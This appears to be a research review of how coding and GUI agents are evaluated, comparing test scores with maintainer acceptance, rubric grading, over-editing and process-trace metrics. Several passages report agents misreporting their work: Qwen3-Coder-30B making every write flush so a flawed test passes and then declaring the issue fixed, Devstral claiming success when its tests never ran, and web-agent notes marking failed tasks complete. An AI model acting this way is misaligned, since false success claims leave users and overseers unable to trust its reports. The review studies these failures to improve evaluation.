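METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. On average, the raw acceptance rate for the agents' patches was 34.9 points below the test score. Adjusting for the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for human patches reduced the gap to 24.2 points. If T is the average test score and M the average raw acceptance rate, then T − M = 34.9 and T − M/0.68 = 24.2, so T is about 58% and M about 23%. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the agents' passing patches. Dividing by 0.68 raises this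 to 58%, so about four in ten passing patches fell short after the adjustment. METR describes that share as "roughly half".

The baseline is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and the adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the lower end and 30 at the upper. A gap appeared in every project: 18.3 adjusted points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The pytest figure depends on a single reviewer and may partly reflect that person's taste.

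The reviewers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, because METR could not keep those running on old versions of the code. METR instead told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. The issues were also old, and a project's standards may have changed since. Both conditions applied to the human patches too, so the adjustment removes any added strictness that affected both groups equally, but not differences in how reviewers treated the two groups. For example, a maintainer might have accepted an old human patch because they recognised it, which would make the adjusted gap too wide.

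### What the maintainers objected to

Reviewers could reject a patch for not resolving the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's standards. Only the first two reasons suggest a false pass, because the tests never measured quality.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the issue asked. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

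Small complaints alone do not explain the gap between maintainers' judgments and test scores. METR tried a more lenient standard that counted a patch as good if the reviewer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches reached that level. The adjusted scores were still roughly half the test scores.

More importantly, each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can read the review, make changes and submit again. The merged human patches may have gone through several rounds of review. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, and expects that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. But the study shows that a 60% success rate does not mean maintainers could merge the agent's first attempt on 60% of issues.

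### Is the gap growing?

METR also fitted straight lines to the five models' scores by release date. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, so it is not significant at the 5% level.

The difference also depends heavily on GPT-5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the trend was the opposite, with acceptance rising faster than the test score. Five models are too few to say whether acceptance is rising more slowly than test scores.

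The difference in level is much clearer. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. The exact figures are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the estimates extrapolate beyond that range.

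### Merge standards and 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a blind review of this kind with 2026 models. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down what they would require before merging a patch. A patch scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, such as correct behaviour or limits on which files may change. Other criteria, such as readability, only raise or lower a weighted score. The agents receive the project's testing and style guidelines, so they have more information about what a reviewer wants than an agent given only an issue.

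Tests, scripts and judge models apply the criteria, and no maintainer reads the patches. This can make the grading harsher than a live review. In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines straight to the same output. Users see the same text either way, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch fails. In a live review, it might have led to a comment and a quick correction.

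In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. Version 2.0 also separates models that scored similarly on version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Grok 4.7 grew from 5.7 points (53.3% vs. 47.6%) to 14.2 (42.8% vs. 28.6%). Scores from different versions can't be read as one continuous series, because the grading rules changed as well. For instance, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, version 1.1 gives zero to runs that consulted solutions on the internet.

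These scores suggest that late-2026 agents still often miss maintainers' written requirements. They do not update METR's 23%, because Cognition selected difficult tasks and a weighted score is not a share of accepted patches. Lu and colleagues also report no score for ordinary merged human patches, so there is no baseline like METR's 68%.

### One issue in 27, or 59.4% of tasks?

METR counted every failed patch as rejected, which assumes that SWE-bench's tests do not fail patches that a maintainer would merge. In a small check that supported this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks from the same benchmark. The two results need not conflict, because they count different things in different samples.

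| | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers examined | 31 failed patches for 27 issues | Tests and descriptions of 138 tasks |
| Selection | From a pilot and a later check, not at random | Tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs |
| What counted | A failed patch that was valid | A serious flaw in the task's tests or description |
| Result | 1 of 27 issues | 82 of 138 tasks |

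OpenAI had picked difficult tasks, where unfair tests are more common. OpenAI explains in its later audit that pull requests can contain such tests because developers write the tests to validate one specific change. METR's 27 issues came from only three projects, and METR did not choose them for their difficulty.

A flawed test also matters little unless an agent writes a patch that is otherwise correct. In METR's check, a maintainer then had to approve that patch, and these maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written code that had already been merged.

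A rough calculation shows that the two results are consistent. OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. At that rate, four or five of METR's 27 issues would have flawed tests. If the agents' patches for those issues all worked, and maintainers approved them at the same 39% rate as passing patches, METR would expect to find one or two valid patches, and it found one. At OpenAI's rate of 59.4%, the expected number would be about six, but that rate covers only tasks that o3 kept failing.

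METR's check is too small to support much by itself, since even a random sample with one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. METR also argues that human reviewers had screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, but OpenAI's audit weakens that argument considerably. The main result still holds at either rate. The raw acceptance rate rises by 1.6 points if maintainers would merge 3.7% of the failed patches, and by 8 points if they would merge 19%, which still leaves a raw gap of about 27 points.

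### Edits that the tests do not need

A patch can fix the bug and still contain changes that nobody asked for. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured this in 7,660 passing patches by 18 models. Most were for SWE-bench Verified, and 932 were for DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages. The researchers split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests then failed, the block was needed. The share of needed blocks is the patch's necessity precision:

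NP = needed blocks / all blocks

Their main measure includes only program code and leaves out tests, documentation and comments.

Suppose an agent working on the invented online shop corrects the discount and, in the same patch, makes the program ignore unknown discount codes instead of reporting an error. Of the two changes, only the correction makes the hidden test fail when undone, so NP is 1/2. A customer who mistypes a code now pays full price without warning, and a reviewer would have to notice this.

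On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. Much of the excess is harmless or even welcome, since 61% of the extra edits were to tests and 13% to documentation. On average, 11% of the code blocks in a patch were unneeded. Goel and colleagues examined such blocks more closely and found that 89% changed what the program does, so reviewers can't safely skip them.

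By the same measure, developers' patches had slightly more unneeded code than the agents' (an NP of 0.864 against 0.887), but this order depends on the definition of "needed". Because the tests miss some necessary behaviour, the team had a model write small scripts that run the changed code. Under a stricter definition, a block that the tests do not need still counts as needed if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. Developers then lead by 4.5 points, but this definition favours them because their changes always match their own patch. If any change in behaviour counts as needed, the agents are ahead again by 0.8 points. It is therefore still unclear whether agents over-edit more than developers.

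Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Claude. Across the 18 models, success rate and code necessity were almost unrelated on this benchmark (a rank correlation of −0.10). On DeepSWE, the correlation was −0.59, meaning that models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

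A reviewer would not necessarily remove an unneeded block, and the team has not yet collected human judgements on this. One of its experiments gives reason for caution, because about 11% of the patches failed the benchmark's tests after an automatic procedure deleted code that the task required. The procedure deleted a block whenever the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it.

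### Rubrics for tests and refactoring

Maintainers also judge the tests that come with a change, but METR's reviewers had to disregard those tests. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small faults in patched code and found that the agents' added tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 77.1% for the benchmark's tests. Many of the extra test edits therefore help catch faults.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) treats test writing as a separate task. The benchmark has 90 test-writing tasks, 124 questions about codebases, and 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing what it does. In a test-writing task, the agent's tests must pass on the working program and fail after the graders replace the relevant functions with empty stand-ins. A judge model then applies a rubric, a list of yes-or-no statements written by professional engineers. The rubrics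 for test-writing and refactoring tasks have about 17 statements each.

In one task, the agent has to test how the document manager paperless-ngx handles incoming mail. The tests are also run on a broken version of the program that does nothing and returns zero. GPT-5.4 tested a case where the correct result is also zero, so its test passed on the broken version. The reference tests check that the program marks messages as read, deletes them or moves them, so they fail on the broken version.

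Under the rubrics for test writing, tests should cover all the required cases, be in the right place, follow the project's conventions and reuse its local helper functions, but only coverage counts towards the score. An agent can therefore ignore every convention and still pass, although the rubric records the lapse. Agents followed project-wide conventions better than local ones. For refactoring, the agent must achieve the intended structure, remove the old code and avoid harmful patterns, but documentation updates do not count.

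The rubrics make the largest difference in refactoring. If only the tests counted, every model would pass 60% to 80% of the tasks, but the share that meets all the mandatory statements is about 15 to 40 points lower. In test writing, the gap between the stand-in check and the rubric is about 10 to 15 points. With all checks combined, the best results were 44.4% for test writing (GPT-5.4) and 48.6% for refactoring (Claude Opus 4.7).

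These gaps arise partly because a patch must satisfy every mandatory statement to pass. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of satisfying each of ten statements, it will satisfy all ten only about 60% of the time. A low pass rate can therefore mean that many patches have one fault each, and a maintainer would treat those differently from patches with ten faults.

Raghavendra and colleagues compared their judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, with human graders on 200 rubric verdicts. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the team instructed the judge to decide only whether a patch has the feature that a rubric statement describes, not whether the feature is desirable. The engineers who wrote the rubrics chose the features. Three other experts audited each task, and the team dropped any statement that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous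 or too prescriptive.

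## Measuring how coding agents reach a result

Tests and reviewers check the finished patch, which doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) compares two agents that fixed the same Django bug with almost identical patches. One found the right file, edited it once and submitted without running anything. The other wrote a script to reproduce the bug, made several edits, repeated a failed edit twice and ran its script before submitting. Neither ran the project's existing tests. SWE-bench counts each run as one success.

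### From a log to a sequence of actions

Comparing thousands of runs requires a common format, because every scaffold's logs are different. Claude Code, for example, may split a single model response across several entries. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applies a tool called TraceProbe to 2,500 runs. TraceProbe assigns each step one of nine action types, such as searching, reading a file, writing a file or running a command. It also records each action's outcome, such as whether an edit failed, survived to the end or was lost to a later edit.

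The same command can serve different purposes at different points in a run. An agent that runs the tests before editing anything is probably looking for the bug, while one that runs them after an edit is checking the fix. Liu and colleagues therefore sort actions into localization (L), patching (P) and validation (V) using rules that depend on whether the agent has already changed the program and whether the file involved is a test. A short run might be recorded as L-L-L-P-V. Their tool, Graphectory, also draws each run as a graph with one node for every distinct action. If the agent repeats an action, the path returns to the same node, which makes loops easy to find.

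Such labels can be quite reliable. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) had five software engineers and two language models sort 200 actions into exploration, implementation, verification and orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). Agreement was high (kappa = 0.933). The team's automatic rules matched the consensus label for 93.8% of the 192 actions that had one. Most disagreements were about an agent reading a file after editing, when it may be checking its work or looking for something else.

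The labels describe what an agent did, but judging whether it worked well requires a standard. AgentLens takes its standard from other successful runs, TRAJEVAL from the reference patch, and ProcBench from a list of defects.

### AgentLens: comparison with other passing runs

Sahoo and colleagues started with 2,614 runs by eight models in the OpenHands scaffold, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They kept only the tasks with at least five passing runs, which left 47 tasks and 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 had passed.

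For each task, AgentLens merges passing runs into a tree of acceptable paths, known as a prefix tree acceptor. It lays out the first run as a chain of actions and then adds the others. Runs share a path while their actions are equivalent, such as reading overlapping lines of the same file, and branch where their actions differ. Each path from start to finish is one known way to solve the task. AgentLens never compares a run with a tree that includes that run.

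It then computes a quality score q from six components, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

q = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages present + 0.12 × stage order + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Coverage is the share of the best-matching path that the run contains. Alignment also considers the order of the actions and how many of the run's own actions match. The next two terms compare the run's stages with those of the reference. Outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Coherence measures forward progress:

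coherence = 100 × forward moves / (forward + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

Suppose an agent explores, edits, blindly repeats the edit, tests, goes back to exploring, edits again and tests again. Four of its six moves go forward, one goes back and one is a blind retry, so its coherence is 100 × 4/5 × 5/6, or about 67. The backward move lowers the score even if the agent had a good reason for it, such as a failed test.

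A passing run is "ideal" if q is at least 70, "solid" from 47 up to 70, and "lucky" below 47. By this definition, 20.2% of passes were ideal, 69.1% solid and 10.7% lucky. A low score does not show that the agent succeeded by chance, though the word "lucky" suggests it did. The cutoff of 47 is also somewhat arbitrary. Sahoo and colleagues rounded it up from 46.4, which best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study, but the score in that study had different components and weights from q.

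Automatic rules divide the 122 lucky passes into five types:

| Type | Runs | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | Repeated attempts or loops, with nearly half of the run wasted on average |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | Little overlap with known solutions |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | At most eight steps and no testing |
| Different but valid | 15 | A solution outside the known paths |
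| Excessive exploration | 5 | A very long, unfocused search |

The incomplete fixes supposedly passed because the tests didn't cover the missing parts. But this is inferred by applying rules to the runs, based mainly on how little they overlap with known solutions, and not from additional tests of the patches. In one puzzling example, a task from the Python library requests, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the program. A GPT-4.1 run on the same task, classed as brute force under the rules, made no edit either. Every SWE-bench task has at least one test that fails without a fix, so neither run should have passed. Perhaps the analysis missed an edit, or the recorded verdict is wrong. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes.

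All eight models change places when ranked by the average quality of their passing runs:

| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
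| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

GPT-4o rose from eighth to third when ranked by quality, but the quality score ignores the roughly two thirds of its runs that failed, so the rise does not make it a good choice for fixing bugs. The quality ranking was identical on the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once, which suggests that GPT-4o did not rise merely by solving only the easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped because it produced 17 of the 19 minimal, unverified passes, in which a model finds a fix within a few steps and submits it untested.

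### TRAJEVAL: comparison with the reference patch

TRAJEVAL, from Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, needs no other runs. It lists the files and functions that the reference patch changes, on average 1.4 files and 2.1 functions per task. It then lists the files the agent opened, the functions it read and the functions its final patch changed. Each of these stages (search, read and edit) gets two scores:

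precision = relevant items the agent reached / all items it reached

recall = relevant items the agent reached / all relevant items

Suppose the reference patch changes four functions, and an agent reads ten functions, including three of those four. Its read precision is 3/10 = 0.30 and its read recall is 3/4 = 0.75. If it then edits two functions, one of which is among the four, its edit precision is 1/2 = 0.50 and its edit recall is 1/4 = 0.25.

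Kim and colleagues look for the first stage of a failed run where recall is below 0.5. The agent in the example passed the reading stage but failed at choosing what to edit. If a failed run passes all three stages, the agent edited at least half of the right functions, but its patch still failed the tests.

They applied this to 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-agent scaffold, 65% to 69% of the five stronger models' failures cleared all three stages, which means the agents had mostly found the right place but written the wrong code. On PolyBench Verified, whose tasks come from projects in four programming languages, only 21% to 33% of the same models' failures did. In many more runs, the agents never found the right files or functions. The conclusion that capable agents fail at writing code rather than finding it therefore holds for SWE-bench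 Verified but not for PolyBench Verified, and the models may remember SWE-bench Verified's well-known Python projects from training.

Kim and colleagues examined 914 of the failed runs that had reached the right place. In 39.7% of them, the agent later abandoned or damaged its own progress, a pattern they call coherence collapse. In five runs, the agent produced a patch identical to the reference and then ruined it. All five patches passed when the team submitted them, as copies of the reference should. The harder problem is recognising when to stop without seeing the reference, and these five cases do not solve it.

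Average read precision was only about 0.05, so agents read roughly 20 functions for each one that the reference patch changes. Some of that reading was surely unnecessary, but developers also read the functions that call the one they want to change, and TRAJEVAL counts those as irrelevant.

### ProcBench and TraceProbe: scanning for defects

A third approach is to check for defects in how an agent works without prescribing the steps it should take. *ProcBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines 11 defects in four groups: context management, tool use, workflow and tool consistency. For example, "ghost context" is outdated material that still takes up space in the model's input, and a "duplicate step" is a tool call repeated when nothing relevant has changed.

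ProcBench converts a log into standard events, scores each defect and applies exemptions so that, for example, deliberately rerunning the tests does not count as duplication. It then converts the score into a probability that the defect is real. To tune and test this procedure, two people independently labelled 200 runs (100 from SWE-bench Verified, 60 from TerminalBench and 40 from AndroidBench), and a third settled disagreements.

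The automatic labels match the human ones better for some defects than for others. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, is 0.85 for both ghost context and duplicate steps, but only 0.53 to 0.61 for three more abstract defects of workflow and tool quality. In the worst case, "weak tool", 45% of the alarms are false. These figures may overstate the detectors' accuracy because they cover all 200 runs, including 80 that He and colleagues used to tune the detectors. The stated probabilities differ from the actual frequency of defects by about 14 percentage points on average, compared with 23 for yes-or-no alarms.

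ProcBench mostly ranks stronger and weaker systems in the same broad order as success rates do, whereas AgentLens changed the order of all eight models. The two methods evidently measure different things, both called process quality.

Shu and colleagues test simpler rules on more runs. TraceProbe flags a "search loop" when an agent searches or reads at least ten times in a row without editing or testing. Search loops occurred in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. Of the 2,500 runs, 685 failed, so about 34% of runs with a search loop failed, compared with 22% of those without one. Much of this difference may reflect task difficulty, because search loops are twice as common on hard tasks as on easy ones.

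Only the search loop was consistently linked to failure on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Ending a run without a recognised test command, another plausible warning sign, was slightly more common in successful runs (63.2%) than in failed ones (58.2%). Repeatedly reading a file, editing it without lasting effect and reading it again was linked to failure on SWE-bench Verified but to success on SWE-Bench Pro.

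### Planting the errors in advance

Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, do not need a model route because they plant errors in known locations. Their benchmark, EnConda-Bench, contains 4,201 altered versions of the installation instructions for 323 projects. An agent has to identify the type of error, describe it, suggest a fix and write a script that sets up the project. These intermediate results are much like the subgoals in some GUI benchmarks, which are states a run should reach on its way to the goal.

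| Scaffold, both with Claude 4 | Error described correctly | Correct fix suggested | Working setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

The two scaffolds diagnose errors about equally well, but Repo2Run, which is built for installation tasks, fixes more of the errors it diagnoses. The setup rate alone would not show whether its advantage comes from diagnosing errors or fixing them.

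Kuang and colleagues attribute the drop from fixes to working setups partly to agents that fail to act on their own correct suggestions. Arithmetic may explain most of it. The instructions contain 2.25 errors on average, and the setup works only if the agent fixes all of them. An agent that fixes each of two errors with a probability of 47.3% will fix both about 22% of the time, almost exactly Repo2Run's result. The same calculation gives 13% for OpenHands, slightly more than it achieved. (A judge model decides whether descriptions and fixes are correct, so those columns also depend on the judge's accuracy.)

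### When the agent's own tests pass

An agent usually has to decide when it is finished, and passing tests are its main evidence. That evidence is weaker the more often wrong patches pass, but direct measurements of this rate are hard to find. About 11% of wrong patches passed the test suites that GPT-5.6-sol wrote for SWEPATCHTEST, and about 26% passed those that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote. Those patches came from other runs, however. An agent that tests its own patch can build the same misunderstanding into the patch and the test, so wrong patches may well pass its tests more often.

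Existing tests are even weaker evidence that the fix itself is correct. In the invented online shop, the original faulty formula passes all of them because none involves a discount code.

*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do after their tests pass. The researchers replayed about 6,000 runs by eight open models and used the hidden tests to grade the patch at each step. They defined a "self-test" as any command that runs the repository's tests after the agent has changed something. After its first passing self-test, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands. In 80% to 87% of those runs in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, it then submitted the patch it already had when that test passed.

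What would be lost by stopping at a pass? Yang and colleagues break the answer into three factors:

loss in success rate = share of runs stopped × share of those whose patch would have changed × net repairs per change

Net repairs are later changes that turn a wrong patch into a right one, minus those that turn a right patch into a wrong one. If a rule stopped 70% of runs, 40% of those would have changed their patch, and each change brought 0.10 net repairs on average, the loss would be 2.8 percentage points. The 70% and 0.10 are invented, but the 40% and the 2.8-point loss are actual results for SWE-agent. In mini-SWE-agent, only 10% of the stopped runs would have changed their patch, and the loss was 0.3 points. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early helped.

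The self-tests can be unreliable even when the loss is small, because the formula counts only the wrong patches that the agent would have gone on to repair. If a wrong patch passes and the agent never changes it, the run fails whether or not it stops early, so the patch adds nothing to the loss.

Agents can also misread a check that worked properly. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) gave two models records of test runs and asked for the facts, a verdict and a statement of what the verdict covered. Of 128 expected answers, 122 contained a usable verdict, all of them correct. But 16 of the answers misreported facts and another 11 claimed more than the tests had shown, which left 95 of the 128 right in every respect.

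In a separate set of 118 repair attempts, Gao traced how a faulty patch passed its test. The agent had to fix a Django output wrapper whose `flush` command, which should send waiting text on immediately, didn't reach the underlying output. The official test writes some text, calls `flush`, writes again, and then checks whether the underlying output was flushed at any time. Qwen3-Coder-30B made every write trigger a flush but left the `flush` command broken, so the test passed and the agent declared the issue fixed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after the first write and then called `flush`, nothing reached the underlying output. The patch also crashed on outputs that can't be flushed, which had worked before.

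On another Django task, the model Devstral Small 2 claimed success although its tests had never run. Its patch used a name without importing it, in a function the test program needs to start. An agent that treats "no failures" as "passed" will make this mistake, and a log that records only the final claim won't show it. Both models are small, and these single cases are weak evidence of how often stronger agents do the same.

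### Does a process score punish unusual but valid routes?

The main objection to all these scores is that there are many good ways to fix a bug. A developer who starts from an error message and one who starts from the project's history may read entirely different files and reach the same solution.

AgentLens has this problem to some degree. In one of its lucky passes, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it and tested the fix, which is what the method is meant to reward. The run scored 37 because it overlapped with only 11.3% of the known solution. Leaving out all 15 "different but valid" runs lowers the lucky share from 10.7% to 9.4% and does not change the order of models by lucky share. The problem could be larger than this, because the 15 are only the runs that fitted none of the other categories, and no reviewer confirmed that the other lucky runs took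 bad routes.

The choice of reference runs also affects the results. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the trees from a new draw of passing runs and left out those by the model under test, the lucky share was 8.3%. In a direct comparison, seven of the eight models scored lower, by up to 3.8 points, when the tree contained none of their own runs. Models apparently have recognisable ways of working, and they score higher when their way is already in the tree. Still, about 53% of passing runs followed an atypical but orderly path, and most of these were rated solid because coherence also raises the score.

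The objection is weak against TRAJEVAL's edit recall. On 350 tasks that at least two models solved, the successful patches changed exactly the same functions in 93.7% of cases and overlapping sets of functions in the rest. These tasks are probably easier than average, though, and harder ones may allow more variety. The objection is still strong against read precision, because agreement about which functions to change doesn't show which ones an agent should read first.

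Shu and colleagues tested whether the choice of reference matters by comparing agent runs first with a fixed successful run, then with the most efficient successful run for the same task. Switching references changed the assessment of which files the agent had chosen in only 0.69% of comparisons, but it changed the assessment of how stable the agent's edits were in 22.1%. A single reference run is evidently a poor standard for how much rewriting is normal.

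Defect lists don't require a preferred route, but they can still penalise thoroughness. For example, an agent that does ten reads in a row on a difficult task may be preparing carefully.

### Do better processes lead to more correct code?

Process scores are somewhat related to test results. For a randomly chosen pair of one passing and one failing run, a version of the AgentLens score that ignores the outcome is higher for the passing run about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simpler method, which compares a run with each passing run separately and keeps the best match, reaches 80.5%. The tree is useful for showing where a run left the known paths, but it doesn't improve the prediction.

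Correlations like this can't show that a bad process causes failure, because difficult tasks produce both messy runs and wrong patches. Intervening during a run is more informative. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that watches for problems such as repeated actions, sends the agent a message and sometimes rolls back its last steps. On tasks that had repeatedly led to problematic runs, the monitor raised the resolve rate by between 6.9% and 23.5%, depending on the model.

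Kim and colleagues notified GPT-5 whenever it opened a file that the reference patch changes, and its success rate rose by 4.6 percentage points. The notification gives away part of the answer, so the gain shows the value of information more than the value of an orderly process. In a version that needs no reference patch, the agent was notified when at least three of six other models had opened the same file. Its success rate rose from 66.0% to 69.0%, as it solved 39 tasks it had failed without the notifications and failed 24 it had solved. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

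All of this evidence relies on the benchmark's own tests to measure correctness, and those tests pass some incorrect patches. The more important question for users is whether a passing patch is more likely to be wrong if it came from a poor process. None of these studies checks whether low-scoring passes contain more hidden bugs or whether maintainers reject them more often. Sahoo and colleagues also suggest that high-scoring runs would make better training examples. They describe an experiment that could test this but have not run it.

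Researchers could already run a first check for hidden bugs, because SWE-ABS has stronger tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified and the AgentLens runs are public. They could run the stronger tests on the patches from those runs and compare lucky with ideal passes on the same tasks. With 122 lucky passes, 16 of them from the doubtful requests task, this comparison could detect only a large difference.

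## Step-by-step checks of GUI agents

A GUI agent's run ends with a changed program or website, or sometimes just a page on the screen, rather than a patch that can be compared with a reference. Process checks for GUI agents therefore usually measure which subgoals a run reaches.

### What the last screen leaves out

Some steps an agent has to take don't show on the final screen. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of buying the cheapest wireless mouse. One agent sorts the list by price and takes the first mouse, while another takes the first mouse it sees without sorting. Both runs end on a purchase page with a wireless mouse, so a check of that page passes both.

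In the invented web shop, a checker that reads the database will detect that the agent never saved the address it typed, even if the screen looks right. But it won't detect whether the agent sorted the list of mice, because sorting doesn't change the database.

Pass/fail grading also gives the same zero to an agent that fails at the ninth subgoal as to one that fails at the first, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026). Failed runs often get a long way. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed GPT-5.5's runs on 165 web tasks. In the 40 failed runs that used all 25 steps and could be analysed, the agent had reached an average of 56.2% of the subgoals at its best point, and at least 80% in eight of them. The agent's own notes can't replace a check, since they listed the task as 100% complete in seven of the 102 failed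 runs.

### ProBench and the steps that leave no trace

ProBench has over 200 tasks in 34 phone apps, some in English and some in Chinese. A judge can grade its state-related tasks, such as looking up an account balance, from the last screenshot alone. Its process-related tasks also require checking the agent's earlier steps. For example, an agent asked for the menu of the highest-rated sushi restaurant in Tokyo has to choose the city, limit the search to sushi and compare the ratings, and the menu alone doesn't show whether it did.

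A component called the Process Provider turns each click into a line of text. It can do this by reading the app's accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen. It finds the smallest clickable element around the clicked point and records its label. If the element has no label, it uses the element's internal name, such as `filter_icon`, and the labels of any elements inside it. Where the tree is incomplete or messy, a model can instead compare the screenshots from before and after the click to describe what happened. A judge model then reads these lines of text with the last screenshot and decides whether the run passes.

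Humans agreed with 96.0% of the verdicts on state-related tasks. On process-related tasks, they agreed with 89.7% when the text came from the accessibility tree and 94.1% when it came from the screenshots. The main experiments used the accessibility tree.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among ten models, all now old, completing 45.6% of the state-related tasks and 27.9% of the process-related ones. Errors by the judge probably don't explain the gap. Roughly 10% of its verdicts were wrong, and even if all of those had failed an agent that should have passed, the process score would rise only to about 38%. But the process-related tasks may be harder, because filtering and sorting take extra steps and every task has the same 15-step limit.

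Yang and colleagues do not report how many runs would have passed if judged only by the last screen, but their other figures give an upper limit. Gemini failed about 60% of all tasks and never declared the task complete in 90% of those failures, so at most 6% of its runs ended with a mistaken claim of success. In one of these runs, Gemini had to find the cheapest goggles but just scrolled through the page and stopped. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which gave up less often, the limit is about 18%. Skipped steps may therefore matter more for current agents, which finish many more of their tasks.

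### Three scores for one address change

ProBench still gives only a pass or a fail. Partial credit requires a list of subgoals and a rule for combining them into a score, and the choice of rule can change which agent scores higher.

The earlier web-shop task, changing the address on order 1042 from Dover to 8 Mill Lane, Ashford, has four ordered subgoals:

1. Open order 1042.
2. Enter the new street.
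3. Enter the new town.
4. Save the address.

Let z₁ be 1 if the run reaches the first subgoal and 0 if it doesn't, and so on up to z₄. Three possible scores are:

pass or fail = z₁ × z₂ × z₃ × z₄

share reached = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) / 4

score to first miss = (z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄) / 4

The last formula stops giving credit at the first missed subgoal, because every later product contains a zero.

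Two agents try the task twice each. Agent A does everything right on one try and never finds the order on the other. On both tries, Agent B saves the new street but leaves "Dover" in the form.

| | Subgoals reached in run 1 | Subgoals reached in run 2 | Pass rate | Average share reached | Average score to first miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 0% | 75% | 50% |

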